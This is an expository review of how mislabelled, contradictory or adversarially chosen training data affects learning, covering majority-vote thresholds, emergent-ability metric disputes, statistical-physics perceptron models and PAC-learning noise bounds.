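# Does a Small Share of Inconsistent Training Data Cause Sudden Failures to Learn Intended Behaviour?

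## What counts as inconsistent data, and what counts as a threshold

Machine-learning models acquire most of their behaviour from training data, and any large collection of training data contains some bad examples, because annotators slip, guidelines conflict, answer keys have misprints, and some questions have no answer. The intended behaviour is what developers want the model to do on new inputs despite these examples, as distinct from what it does on the training examples. The harm from a small share of bad examples might grow in proportion to the share, so that doubling the errors doubles the harm. Or there might be a threshold below which errors hardly matter and above which the model fails to learn the intended behaviour. A developer can trade data quality against cost if the harm is proportional, but needs to know where the threshold is if there is one.

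Developers train models in several ways, so bad data can enter by different routes. In the simplest, the model makes a prediction from an input, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded answer more probable. Language models are first trained this way, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Demonstrations are examples in which a person or another model has written a good response to a request, and the model learns to imitate it. Developers often use them for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen data set. A preference label records only which of two answers a judge thought better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the better one. In training with rewards, the model makes its own attempts without a supplied answer, a checker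 scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

A bad demonstration gives the model a wrong answer to copy, and a bad preference label ranks a pair of answers in the wrong order. A checker can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or fail to reward a right one (a false negative). Youden's index combines these two errors by subtracting the rate at which the checker rewards wrong answers from the rate at which it rewards right ones.

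### Kinds of bad data

Labelling errors are random if they are equally likely on every example, or if their likelihood depends only on the true answer. For example, an annotator labelling data for an arithmetic tutor might type 54 as the answer to 7 × 8, and be just as likely to make a mistake on any other product. Errors are systematic if they follow another feature of the example that a model can learn, such as its format, its topic or a keyword. If the answer key always accepts 0.5 and rejects 1/2, a model that learns this pattern will fit the training data better than one that simply does the arithmetic.

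Two examples can contradict each other without either being a mistake. Asked to divide −7 by 2 and give a remainder, one annotator records −4 remainder 1 and another records −3 remainder −1. Both follow accepted conventions, but no single rule of the intended kind fits both examples. An ill-posed example has no determinate right answer. For instance, a data set might give "3 p.m." as the arrival time of a train that leaves at noon and travels at 60 kilometres an hour, although the distance is missing from the question.

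Legitimate exceptions do not count as inconsistent data. Any number except zero gives 1 when divided by itself, so a training example that marks 0 ÷ 0 as undefined is correct even though it departs from the pattern of thousands of others. A rare exception and a rare error can look the same in the training set, and a cleaning procedure that deletes whatever disagrees with the majority will delete both. They can be told apart on new inputs, where only the exception still holds.

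These boundaries depend on what the developer intends. The two remainders no longer contradict each other once each question includes the convention to use. Random errors also produce contradictions whenever the same question appears twice with different answers.

### Dose and response

A dose-response curve plots a measured behaviour, such as accuracy on new questions, against the amount of bad data in training. It is similar to a learning curve, which *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines as a learner's expected error on new data plotted against the number of training examples. The expected error is an average over many possible training sets, because any single set may produce an unusually low or high error.

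As the error rate (the share of training examples that are wrong) rises, accuracy may fall in a straight line, with each extra percentage point of errors lowering it by about the same amount. It may instead stay nearly level and then drop across a narrow range of error rates. The drop may also come at a certain number of bad examples, regardless of how many good ones there are. Or accuracy may stay level over the whole range tested, though a flat line from 0 to 20% does not rule out a collapse at 50%.

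Whether adding good data reduces the harm from bad examples depends on whether their rate or their count matters. Five hundred bad examples make up 1% of a set of 50,000 and 0.01% of a set of 5 million. The larger set is far safer if the harm depends on the rate, but no safer if it depends on the count. Adding errors to a data set of fixed size raises both, so an experiment has to hold one constant and vary the other to separate their effects. It also matters whether bad examples are added to the good ones or replace them, because replacement leaves the model with fewer good examples, which may account for part of any drop in performance.

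### A vote that turns into a step

A mechanism as simple as majority voting can produce a threshold in the error rate. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a learner sees each question n times. Each recorded answer is independently wrong with probability q. The learner outputs whichever answer it saw more often. Its own error rate is then as follows.

| Error rate in the data (q) | n = 1 | n = 11 | n = 101 |
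|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.03% | practically 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 8% | below 0.01% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |

With one sighting, the learner's error rate equals q, the error rate in its data, so the dose-response curve is a straight line. With more sightings, the curve becomes S-shaped. With 11, the learner's error rate rises from 10% to 90% as q goes from about 0.32 to 0.68, and with 101, it does so between about 0.44 and 0.56. The width of this range shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sightings, and as n grows without limit the curve becomes a step at q = 0.5.

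The step is at q = one half because of what happens when two more answers are added to an odd number of them. The extra pair can change the outcome only if the vote was decided by one. It makes the outcome wrong if the right answer led by one and both new answers are wrong, and makes it right if the wrong answer led by one and both new answers are right. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of the cost and quality of repeated annotation, compares the probabilities of these two cases and gives an exact condition. For odd n, the extra pair does no harm if and only if q is at most one half. Close to the step, though, many more answers are needed. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) shows that the error of the vote is at most 2·exp(−n(1 − 2q)²/2), so halving the distance between q and one half quadruples the number of answers needed for the same guarantee.

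The threshold of one half is specific to this toy example and should not be generalised far beyond it. When a question has several right answers, the correct votes split among them, which lowers the threshold. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that with up to ℓ correct answers, the most popular answer can be wrong once a fraction 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes are wrong, which is a fifth for four correct answers. Scattered errors raise the threshold, because a right answer can win with far less than half the votes if no single wrong answer gets many. Repetition does not help against systematic error, because if every copy of a question has the same wrong answer, that answer wins unanimously. A plain vote is also not always the best way to combine answers. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) derives the limits on annotation noise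 within which it is optimal.

Language models can do something close to this vote, depending on how they generate text. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that ordinary training on examples drives an ideal learner to reproduce the mix of answers in its data. If 40% of the recorded answers are wrong, 40% of its answers will be wrong too. Temperature, a setting that controls how strongly generation favours the most probable output, can change that share. At temperature 1 the model samples from the learned mix, and near zero it almost always gives the most probable answer, which is the majority's. With two possible answers and the usual definition of temperature, a setting of 0.1 reduces a 40% chance of a wrong answer to about 2%, much as 101 votes do. The same trained model can therefore show a proportional decline or something near a step, depending on the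 temperature the user picks after training.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on the games of players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, and at very low temperature the models played at a rating of around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used less reliable data. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom had 20% of a fictional body of facts right and made independent mistakes about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, and stayed near the experts' own level at temperature 1. It could learn the correct answers despite the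 80% error rate because the experts' mistakes were independent. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions.

In most training sets, a given question appears at most once. A model then has to combine evidence from questions it treats as similar, which makes n hard to define, let alone count.

### Real and apparent thresholds

Sometimes a curve is sharp because of how the results are scored. The best-known dispute about this concerns model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of these jumps to all-or-nothing metrics. If a model gets each token right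 with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L.

The same arithmetic applies to bad data. If adding errors to the training data raises the model's error rate per token from 1% to 2% and then to 5%, the share of perfect 100-token answers falls from 37% to 13% and then to 0.6%. At 0.6%, a 100-question test would more often than not find no perfect answers, and the experimenter would report a collapse.

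Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic performance became smooth when they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers. When they kept the strict metric and added test questions, even the small models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both strict. They did not conclude that abilities never emerge suddenly, and later work supports their caution. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others, because researchers have since found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and inside the networks. Average loss can also hide sudden changes, declining smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly at different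 times.

Averages over training runs can also mislead, because training starts from random parameter values and two runs on identical data can end with different results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% multiple-choice questions, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into one group still near zero and another at or above the 25% that guessing would give. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing rate or better. The split at 10% remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous loss, so the choice of accuracy as the metric does not explain it.

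Their second experiment is closer to inconsistent data. The examples of turning statements into questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. Other sentences in the training set favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of those other sentences favoured the grammatical rule, some runs scored near 0% and others 80 to 100% on sentences where the two rules gave different results. Even when all of them favoured the grammatical rule, some runs learned the shortcut.

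When each run either learns the rule or does not, an average accuracy of 50% describes none of them. If the chance of success changes gradually with the dose, the average will also change gradually, even though no single run partly learns the rule. An experimenter with one run per dose may instead see a sudden drop that is only due to chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in Pythia language models, with ten runs at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. A dose-response study therefore has to report the distribution of its runs' results as well as their mean.

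A curve that passes both checks has only been shown to be steep at one size. In physics, a phase transition is a change that becomes abrupt as the system grows without limit. Experimenters look for one in finite systems using finite-size scaling, which means measuring the same curve at several sizes and checking whether it narrows. A smooth crossover would keep a nonzero width however large the system became. The majority-vote curve narrows as n grows. The curves for all odd n cross at q = 1/2, and they nearly coincide when plotted against (q − 1/2)√n.

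Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the method to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only after much more training. Their networks learned addition modulo a prime p. They treated p as the size of the system and the fraction of the addition table used for training as the dose, and measured how far the network's internal activity concentrated in a few directions. The change in concentration became sharper as p grew, and the curves of a statistic computed across runs crossed at nearly the same fraction for different primes, about 0.39 in a coarse sweep and 0.42 in a finer one. The peak in variation between runs kept rising with p, whereas in a smooth crossover it would have levelled off. Bi, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the transition is continuous or a true jump.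 *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a similar analysis with training time on the horizontal axis, and rescales 350 runs at different p towards a single curve.

The dose was not an amount of bad data in either case. Seidler and Abel (2025) come closer in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*. The accuracy of their image classifiers drops across a range of noise that narrows as a power of model size, but they added the noise to the images at the time of use and left the training labels alone. One obstacle to doing the same for training errors is the amount of computation required. The coarse sweep by Bi and colleagues took 6,500 small networks for a single arithmetic operation, with 50 runs for each combination of 13 primes and 10 fractions. Statistical physicists avoid this computation by using models simple enough to solve exactly in the infinite limit,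 although Viering and Loog warn that the sharp transitions of theory tend to be more gradual in practice.

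## Statistical physics: how noise changes sudden learning in solvable models

Since the 1980s, physicists have applied the mathematics of magnets and other large systems to neural networks with many weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In some of these models, the network jumps from poor to perfect performance when the training data reaches a certain amount. Wrong labels raise that amount, so a network with a fixed training set can fail suddenly as the share of wrong labels rises. Some kinds of labelling error remove the jump altogether.

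### The teacher-student model

In a teacher-student model, one network (the teacher) labels random inputs, and another (the student) learns from the labelled examples. The simplest network is a perceptron, which multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. The most relevant case here is the binary perceptron, in which every weight is also +1 or −1. There are therefore 2^N possible students, one of which is identical to the teacher.

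Alpha (α) is the number of training examples per weight, so a student with 1,000 weights and 1,500 examples has α = 1.5. The overlap R measures how closely the student matches the teacher. It is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if only half do, as expected by chance. A student with 90% of its weights right has R = 0.8. For random inputs, the student's error rate on new examples is (1/π) arccos R, which is 50% at R = 0 and about 20% at R = 0.8.

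The calculations take N to infinity while α stays fixed. A jump can be truly discontinuous in this limit, which finite-size scaling can only approach.

### Why the student improves suddenly

Györgyi in 1990, and Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby in 1992, calculated that the binary student jumps from poor to perfect generalisation at α ≈ 1.24. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that exponentially many students fit all the training examples below this point, which it puts at α ≈ 1.245, and that typically only the teacher does above it.

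Counting students roughly explains why. The number of students with a given overlap R grows exponentially with N, and far more students are near R = 0 than near R = 1. But a student with error rate ε fits all αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN), which shrinks exponentially with N. For α above about 1.45, this probability shrinks faster than the number of students grows at every overlap below 1, so the expected number of imperfect students that fit the data goes to zero. The true transition happens at a smaller α, because a few unusual training sets, which very many imperfect students fit, inflate this average.

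The student cannot approach the teacher gradually because even tiny imperfections cause many training errors. Suppose a student with 10,000 weights has one of them wrong. It disagrees with the teacher on about 0.64% of inputs, those where the teacher's sum is so close to zero that one weight decides the answer. With 12,400 training examples (α = 1.24), it gets about 79 of them wrong. This number grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a large network does not have many nearly perfect students for training to pass through.

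Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (1995), gives a formula that shows the jump directly. It applies to a student that tolerates mistakes, which physicists describe with a temperature. A student that makes E errors on the training set occurs with probability proportional to exp(−βE), where β is the inverse of the temperature. At high temperature β is small, and the student needs correspondingly more examples, so only the product αβ matters. The student then settles at the overlap that minimises a quantity called the free energy:

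βf = ((1 − R)/2) ln((1 − R)/2) + ((1 + R)/2) ln((1 + R)/2) + (αβ/π) arccos(γR)

The first two terms are the entropy with a minus sign and are lowest at R = 0, where most students are. The last term counts training errors and is lowest at R = 1. The parameter γ measures noise and equals 1 when there is none.

With γ = 1, the formula has two minima for a range of αβ. One is always at R = 1, where the free energy is zero. At αβ = 1, the other is at R = 0.32 and has a lower free energy, −0.24, so the student gets 39% of new examples wrong. More data raises the free energy of this second minimum. It reaches zero at αβ = 1.69, where the student still gets about 30% wrong. Beyond that point the minimum at R = 1 is lower, so the student's error rate jumps from about 30% to zero.

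The poor valley persists as a metastable state until αβ = 2.08, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point (Kinzel, 1997, *Phase transitions of neural networks*). A student that starts in this valley can remain stuck even though the data favour the perfect solution.

### Errors on borderline cases

Sporre adds noise by giving the teacher more inputs than the student can see. If the student sees N of the teacher's M inputs, then γ = √(N/M). The hidden inputs act as random noise added to the teacher's sum, and they change the label mainly when the sum was already close to zero. Annotators who make most of their mistakes on borderline cases would have a similar effect. The best rule the student can learn disagrees with a share (1/π) arccos γ of the labels. This share is surprisingly large even when γ is close to 1. For example, hiding 0.6% of the inputs makes 2.5% of the labels contradict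 that rule.

With this noise, small errors in the student's weights cause far fewer extra training errors. At γ = 0.999, a student with one wrong weight out of 10,000 gets only about 17 more training examples wrong than a student with none, compared with 79 without noise. This number levels off at about 18 as the network grows, because noise has scrambled many of the labels that would have revealed the wrong weight. The good valley therefore moves slightly away from R = 1.

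With αβ fixed, the formula also gives a dose-response curve for noise. At αβ = 2, the good valley is deeper as long as fewer than about 4.5% of the labels are wrong (γ = 0.99). At that threshold, the two valleys are equally deep, one at R = 0.9997 and the other at R = 0.71. With slightly more noise, the student's error rate on the learnable rule jumps from under 1% to 25%.

The high-temperature formula is only a rough guide for students that make as few training errors as possible. For these students, Sporre uses the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets, with a correction called one-step replica symmetry breaking. The results are below, with γ converted into the share of labels that contradict the learnable rule.

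| γ | Contradictory labels | α at which the good state appears | α at which the good state takes over | α at which the poor state disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5% | 0.53 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.9990 | 1.4% | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.69 |
| 0.9970 | 2.5% | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.75 |
| 0.9952 | 3.1% | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

A student with 1.5 examples per weight (α = 1.5) generalises well if 1.4% of the labels are contradictory, because the good state has already taken over at α = 1.29. If 2.5% are contradictory, the student generalises poorly, because the good state does not exist until α = 1.64. About one extra percentage point of contradictory labels is therefore enough to change good generalisation to poor. This conclusion comes from comparing rows of the table, since Sporre calculated how performance changes with the amount of data at fixed noise, not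 how it changes with noise at a fixed amount of data.

More data removes the failure. With 2.5% contradictory labels, the student needs 1.64 examples per weight instead of 1.24, about a third more. At α = 2, beyond every transition in the table, performance declines gradually as noise increases, with no jump at any error rate.

The jump vanishes beyond about 3% contradictory labels. The three transition points meet there, and at higher noise there is only one state, in which the student improves smoothly towards the best possible rule as data accumulate. In the high-temperature formula, the jump vanishes at 8.4% (γ = 0.965). With 14% contradictory labels (γ = 0.9), the formula gives error rates on the learnable rule of 30%, 15% and 5% at αβ = 2, 3 and 4.

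The 3% figure comes from a physicist's approximation, not a proof. Sporre compares it with rigorous bounds by Haussler, Kearns, Seung and Tishby, in which the jump disappears at about 2%. The agreement is encouraging, but Viering and Loog point out that a bound on a learning curve can have a jump that the curve itself lacks.

### Errors on random examples

By contrast, errors that are equally likely on every input only rescale αβ in the noise-free problem. If each label is wrong with probability p, a student with overlap R disagrees with the labels at a rate of p + (1 − 2p)(1/π) arccos R. The first p is the same for every student, so it does not affect which overlap is favoured. The second term is the noise-free error rate multiplied by 1 − 2p, which has the same effect as multiplying αβ by 1 − 2p. This factor is Youden's index when both kinds of mistake are equally likely.

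In the high-temperature formula, the jump still occurs at every error rate p below one half and still leads to a perfect match with the teacher. The errors only move it to αβ = 1.69/(1 − 2p). At αβ = 2, the student fails once more than 7.8% of the labels are wrong, compared with 4.5% when the errors fall on borderline cases. Borderline errors do more damage per wrong label because correct labels on those cases would have given the student the most information about its last few wrong weights.

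*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives a condition that leads to the same distinction. Almost exact recovery of the teacher requires that labels near the boundary carry, in a precise sense, unlimited information about small changes in the teacher's sum. Barbier and colleagues note that this typically means noiseless labels. Random flips are an exception, because the probability of a +1 label still changes abruptly, from p to 1 − p, where the sum crosses zero. Gaussian noise in the sum smooths that step, which makes the information finite.

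### Networks with a hidden layer

Schottky and Krey (1997), in *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, found that most sudden transitions still occur with noise in larger networks. Their networks have a hidden layer of K perceptrons, each with its own share of the inputs, and a fixed rule that combines the K outputs into an answer. A committee machine takes a majority vote. A parity machine multiplies the outputs, so its answer depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. The weights can take any value, unlike those of the binary perceptron.

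A committee student starts to generalise from the first examples. A parity student guesses at random until α reaches a critical value, because no single hidden unit's output is correlated with the answer and knowing the teacher roughly barely helps. Schottky and Krey call the onset of learning an "Aha effect". With two hidden units, the overlap grows continuously from zero, but with three or more it jumps.

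Random label errors leave the Aha effect in place but multiply the effective amount of data by about (1 − 2p)², where p is the fraction of wrong labels. One factor of 1 − 2p comes from the teacher's errors. The other comes from the student, because Schottky and Krey set its tolerance for training errors to match the teacher's errors. The student needs about 1.6 times as much data if 10% of the labels are wrong, 4 times as much at 25%, and 25 times as much at 40%. The rescaling is exact for the continuous transition and approximate for the jumps.

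For two hidden units, their formula puts the transition at α = π²/8, or about 1.23 examples per weight, with clean labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, it moves to 1.93. A student with 1.5 examples per weight therefore learns something about the rule if fewer than 4.7% of the labels are wrong, and nothing otherwise. Again, this threshold in the error rate exists only because the amount of data is fixed. Schottky and Krey show that a better choice of the student's tolerance for errors cannot make the transition happen earlier, because matching the teacher's noise already gives the earliest possible start.

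They also added noise to the inputs of the hidden units, which produces errors on borderline cases, as in Sporre's work. The Aha effect still occurred, but at a higher α. In a machine with four hidden units, this noise removed an intermediate jump, where a student that already generalises somewhat suddenly becomes much better. Random label errors did not remove that jump. The binary perceptron fits the same pattern, since its student has also partly learned the rule before the jump, and borderline errors remove the jump while random ones do not.

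In Sporre's results for committee machines with binary weights, the effect of noise depends on where it enters. A student committee with fewer members than the teacher faces noise in the final vote, but it still jumps to the best possible performance at every noise level. The jump comes at α = 1.06 without noise, at 3.2 when 14% of the labels contradict the best learnable rule, and at 22 when a third of them do. If the noise enters at the inputs instead, the jump disappears once about 15% of the labels are contradictory. The corresponding figure for the perceptron was 3%, so neither figure is a general noise limit for sudden learning.

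### Fitting every noisy example

Noise also creates a sharp limit on how many training examples a student can fit. Without noise, a student can fit any number of examples, because a copy of the teacher would fit them all. Even slight noise sets a maximum number of examples per weight, beyond which no student can fit them all. If the labels are completely random, this maximum is about 0.83 for binary weights and 2 for continuous ones.

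Kinzel derives the value for continuous weights from Ludwig Schläfli's nineteenth-century formula for the number of ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two groups. For 250 points in 200 dimensions (α = 1.25), almost every random labelling has a boundary that separates the two labels perfectly. At α = 2 exactly half do, and above α = 2 almost none do in a large network.

A student that has passed this limit can still learn the rule, while one that fits every example has also fitted the wrong labels. Schottky and Krey illustrated this with a perceptron of 10 weights and 20 examples, 5 of them mislabelled. They drew a large number of students at random, and 215 fitted all 20 labels. Many more made exactly one training error. For 1,746 of these, the error was giving the true answer on a mislabelled example, and for 1,146 it was giving a wrong answer on a correctly labelled one.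 If the errors had been spread evenly across the examples, the second group would have been three times as large as the first.

A student that is allowed a few training errors therefore tends to correct bad labels first, because they fit the rule least well. Beyond a certain amount of data, students that tolerate errors generalise better than students that fit as many labels as possible, although tolerating too many errors makes them worse again. A fall in training accuracy below 100% on noisy data therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has failed to learn the intended behaviour.

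### Learnable in principle, hard to find

The original calculations used the replica method, which is not mathematically rigorous. Barbier and colleagues proved its predictions for the best possible learner, which knows the form of the rule and the statistics of any noise. For the binary perceptron without noise, they confirmed the jump to perfect generalisation at α ≈ 1.249.

Barbier and colleagues also analysed an efficient algorithm, generalised approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight. It generalises perfectly only above α ≈ 1.493. Between the two values, the data determine the rule, but they knew of no efficient algorithm that finds it and conjectured that none exists. In their tests, logistic regression, a standard method, did not generalise perfectly even near the higher value.

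This qualifies the example with α = 1.5, which is barely enough data for the message-passing algorithm even with clean labels. The table shows which state training reaches if it can explore all students. With 1.4% contradictory labels, the poor state can still trap training until α reaches 1.69, so a practical algorithm could fail at a lower error rate than the table suggests.

The gap can be wider for other rules. Barbier and colleagues studied a perceptron that outputs +1 if its sum is far from zero in either direction and −1 otherwise. When the cut-off makes both outputs equally common, the best possible learner jumps from random guessing to perfect accuracy at α = 1, while message passing needs α of about 1.57. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, and needed considerably more data to do so.

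### How far this carries over to real networks

The binary perceptron is weak evidence about modern networks because its jump depends on discrete weights, while the weights of a neural network in ordinary training are close to continuous. Barbier and colleagues also solved a perceptron in which some weights are zero and the rest vary continuously. In that model, the best possible error rate falls smoothly as data increase, and message passing achieves it throughout. Viering and Loog likewise found in their review that transitions in perceptrons occur mostly with discrete weights.

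Parity machines have continuous weights and still learn suddenly, so the structure of the rule may be a better guide than the type of weights to whether learning will be sudden. If a rough idea of the rule already improves the answers, as in a committee machine, learning can begin at once. But a student may learn nothing until it has enough data if the pieces of the rule are useless until combined, as in parity. Label errors raise the amount of data it needs. Real tasks probably contain both kinds of structure. Their inputs are also far from random, and training by gradient descent (small steps that reduce the error) need not reach the state with the lowest free energy.

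Experiments on real networks have not yet tested these predictions directly. When Seidler and Abel added noise to test images, accuracy collapsed at the same noise level in all eight standard EfficientNet models. Across a wider range of model sizes, the range of noise levels over which accuracy collapsed shrank by nearly half for each tenfold increase in parameters. But at the collapse point, images keep only about 3% of their original contrast, which leaves hardly any information for a classifier to use. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many wrong labels a network can tolerate during training.

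Training can also stall abruptly when every label is correct. Levien and GrandPre (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data*, studied problems in which each label depends on a single item in a large set, such as the antibody in a blood sample that binds most strongly. The learner is given the whole set and the label, but not which item determined it. It starts by averaging over the items, then learns to concentrate on the highest-scoring one.

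In the limit of large sets and many features per item, gradient descent improves the learner's direction only if the initial guess is close enough to the right one. For the settings used in the simulations, the calculated boundary is an overlap of about 0.29 between the two. Below that, the learner can't pick out the important item from the others, and its direction stops improving altogether. Simulations with finite sets showed the same split, though the stall was less complete. A sudden failure to learn is therefore not, on its own, evidence of bad labels.

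## Proved limits on learning from partly wrong examples

While statistical physicists calculate how one kind of network typically behaves, learning theorists look for guarantees that hold for every rule in a class and every distribution of inputs. They have proved that such guarantees become impossible once the share of wrong examples reaches a threshold, which depends on how the errors arise. For random errors, the threshold is one half. For errors chosen by an adversary, it is close to the error rate the learner is trying to reach. When computing time is limited, it may be close to zero for some rules.

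### Random errors

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the standard framework in 1984, in which a learner should be "probably approximately correct". Given random labelled examples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule whose error rate on new examples is at most ε. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the example of a customs official who searches every traveller for a while to learn to recognise smugglers by sight. The official wants to be right 80% of the time (ε = 0.2) and to be 98% sure of reaching that level (δ = 0.02).

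Suppose the official is considering a million possible rules, one of which is correct. If every search gives the right result, the official can choose any rule that agrees with all the results. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, so ln(N/δ)/ε examples are enough to eliminate every such rule among N candidates with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rules, that is 89 searches. But if even one search misses a stash, the wrong result can eliminate the correct rule too, and may leave no rule that fits all the results.

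Angluin and Laird choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. If each label is wrong with probability p, a rule with a true error rate of d disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of p + d(1 − 2p), just as the perceptron student did. Any bad rule's disagreement rate therefore exceeds the correct rule's by at least ε(1 − 2p). This gap is positive whenever p is below one half, so enough examples will reveal it. Their argument implies that 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε(1 − 2p)]² examples are enough. For the customs official, this gives the following numbers.

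| Wrong labels | Gap in disagreement rates | Sufficient number of searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 920 |
| 10% | 16 points | 1,440 |
| 25% | 10 points | 3,700 |
| 40% | 4 points | 23,000 |
| 49% | 0.4 points | 2.3 million |

The first row is higher than 89 because the general bound does not use the fact that, without errors, the correct rule never disagrees with the examples. From there, the requirement grows as 1/(1 − 2p)², the factor that Schottky and Krey found for their multilayer networks. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) attributes this growth to each label carrying only about (1 − 2p)² bits of information when p is close to one half.

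With unlimited data, learning is possible at every error rate below one half and impossible at one half, where the labels are random. As the error rate approaches one half, the number of examples needed grows smoothly and without limit. If the number of examples is fixed, the guarantee ends at a lower error rate. With 23,000 searches, for instance, it holds for error rates up to 40%. Above that rate the official may still learn the rule, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

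The limit of one half also applies to each kind of input separately, so a low overall share of wrong labels can be misleading. Suppose 60% of the labels are wrong on a format that makes up 10% of the examples, and 1% are wrong on everything else. Only 6.9% of all labels are wrong, but a rule that is wrong on that whole format and right elsewhere disagrees with fewer labels than the correct rule does. A learner that can represent such a rule will settle on it, and its error rate will stay at 10% however much data it gets. Angluin and Laird construct a similar example with two inputs to show that their guarantee does not extend to errors whose rate varies between inputs.

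### Errors chosen by an adversary

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li analysed the worst case, in which an adversary knows the correct rule and can choose any inputs and labels for a share q of the examples. They proved that, for nearly every class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if q is at least ε/(1 + ε), however much data it has.

The proof constructs two rules that the learner cannot tell apart. In a simplified version, the rules disagree on a single input, which makes up 10% of the genuine data. Among 1,000 genuine examples, 100 show this input with its correct label, and the adversary adds another 100 that show it with the opposite label. The learner would see the same data if the other rule were correct, so whichever label it chooses, it will have an error rate of 10% under one of the two rules. The adversary needed 100 examples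 out of 1,100, or 9.1%. In general, it must add as many examples as there are genuine examples of the disputed input. If ε is that input's share of the genuine data and q is the adversary's share of all the data, then q = (1 − q)ε, which gives q = ε/(1 + ε).

A learner that aims for 10% error can therefore tolerate adversarially chosen errors in less than 9.1% of its examples, and one that aims for 1% can tolerate them in less than 0.99%. If the errors were random, learners could still reach both targets with 10% of the examples wrong. Annotators who share a misconception about one kind of question can produce the same data as a deliberate adversary.

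This threshold exists only if the developer fixes the required accuracy in advance. Otherwise, the same formula shows that the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee rises smoothly with q. That rate is about q/(1 − q), which is 1% when q is 1%, 5.3% at 5%, 11% at 10% and 25% at 20%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that a learner can halve these error rates by randomising its answers. For example, it can give each label half the time on the disputed input, so that it is wrong there at most half the time whichever rule is correct. An adversary does more damage per error by changing existing labels than by adding examples. If an input makes up 20% of the data, an adversary can make half its labels wrong by changing 10% of all labels, and a learner that gives fixed answers then risks an error rate of 20%.

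More data helps a learner approach this floor but does not lower it, because the number of errors the adversary can insert grows with the data set. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, when the share of adversarially chosen errors is Δ below the limit, a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is a measure of the complexity of the class of rules. Later experiments with planted documents test whether the share of bad data is the right measure for language models.

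Kearns and Li found a much lower limit for learners that see examples of only one label. One case is learning a rule that accepts an input if it has every attribute on some list, chosen from 101 possible attributes. If the learner is meant to see only accepted inputs, the adversary can make each of 100 rare kinds of accepted input appear in 0.1% of the data, then add a rejected kind at the same rate. The learner cannot tell which of these kinds the rule rejects, so with a target error of 10% it can tolerate errors in less than 0.1% of the examples. The same bound applies if the errors are rejected inputs mislabelled as accepted. With examples of both labels, Angluin and Laird's method learns these rules at any random error rate below one half.

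### The breakdown point

A related concept in statistics is the breakdown point of an estimate, which is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. If 101 measurements are all close to 10, replacing one of them with a million moves the mean to about 9,900. A single bad value is enough to break down the mean, so its breakdown point shrinks to zero as the data set grows. The median stays within the range of the good measurements until 51 of the 101 are bad, so its breakdown point is about one half.

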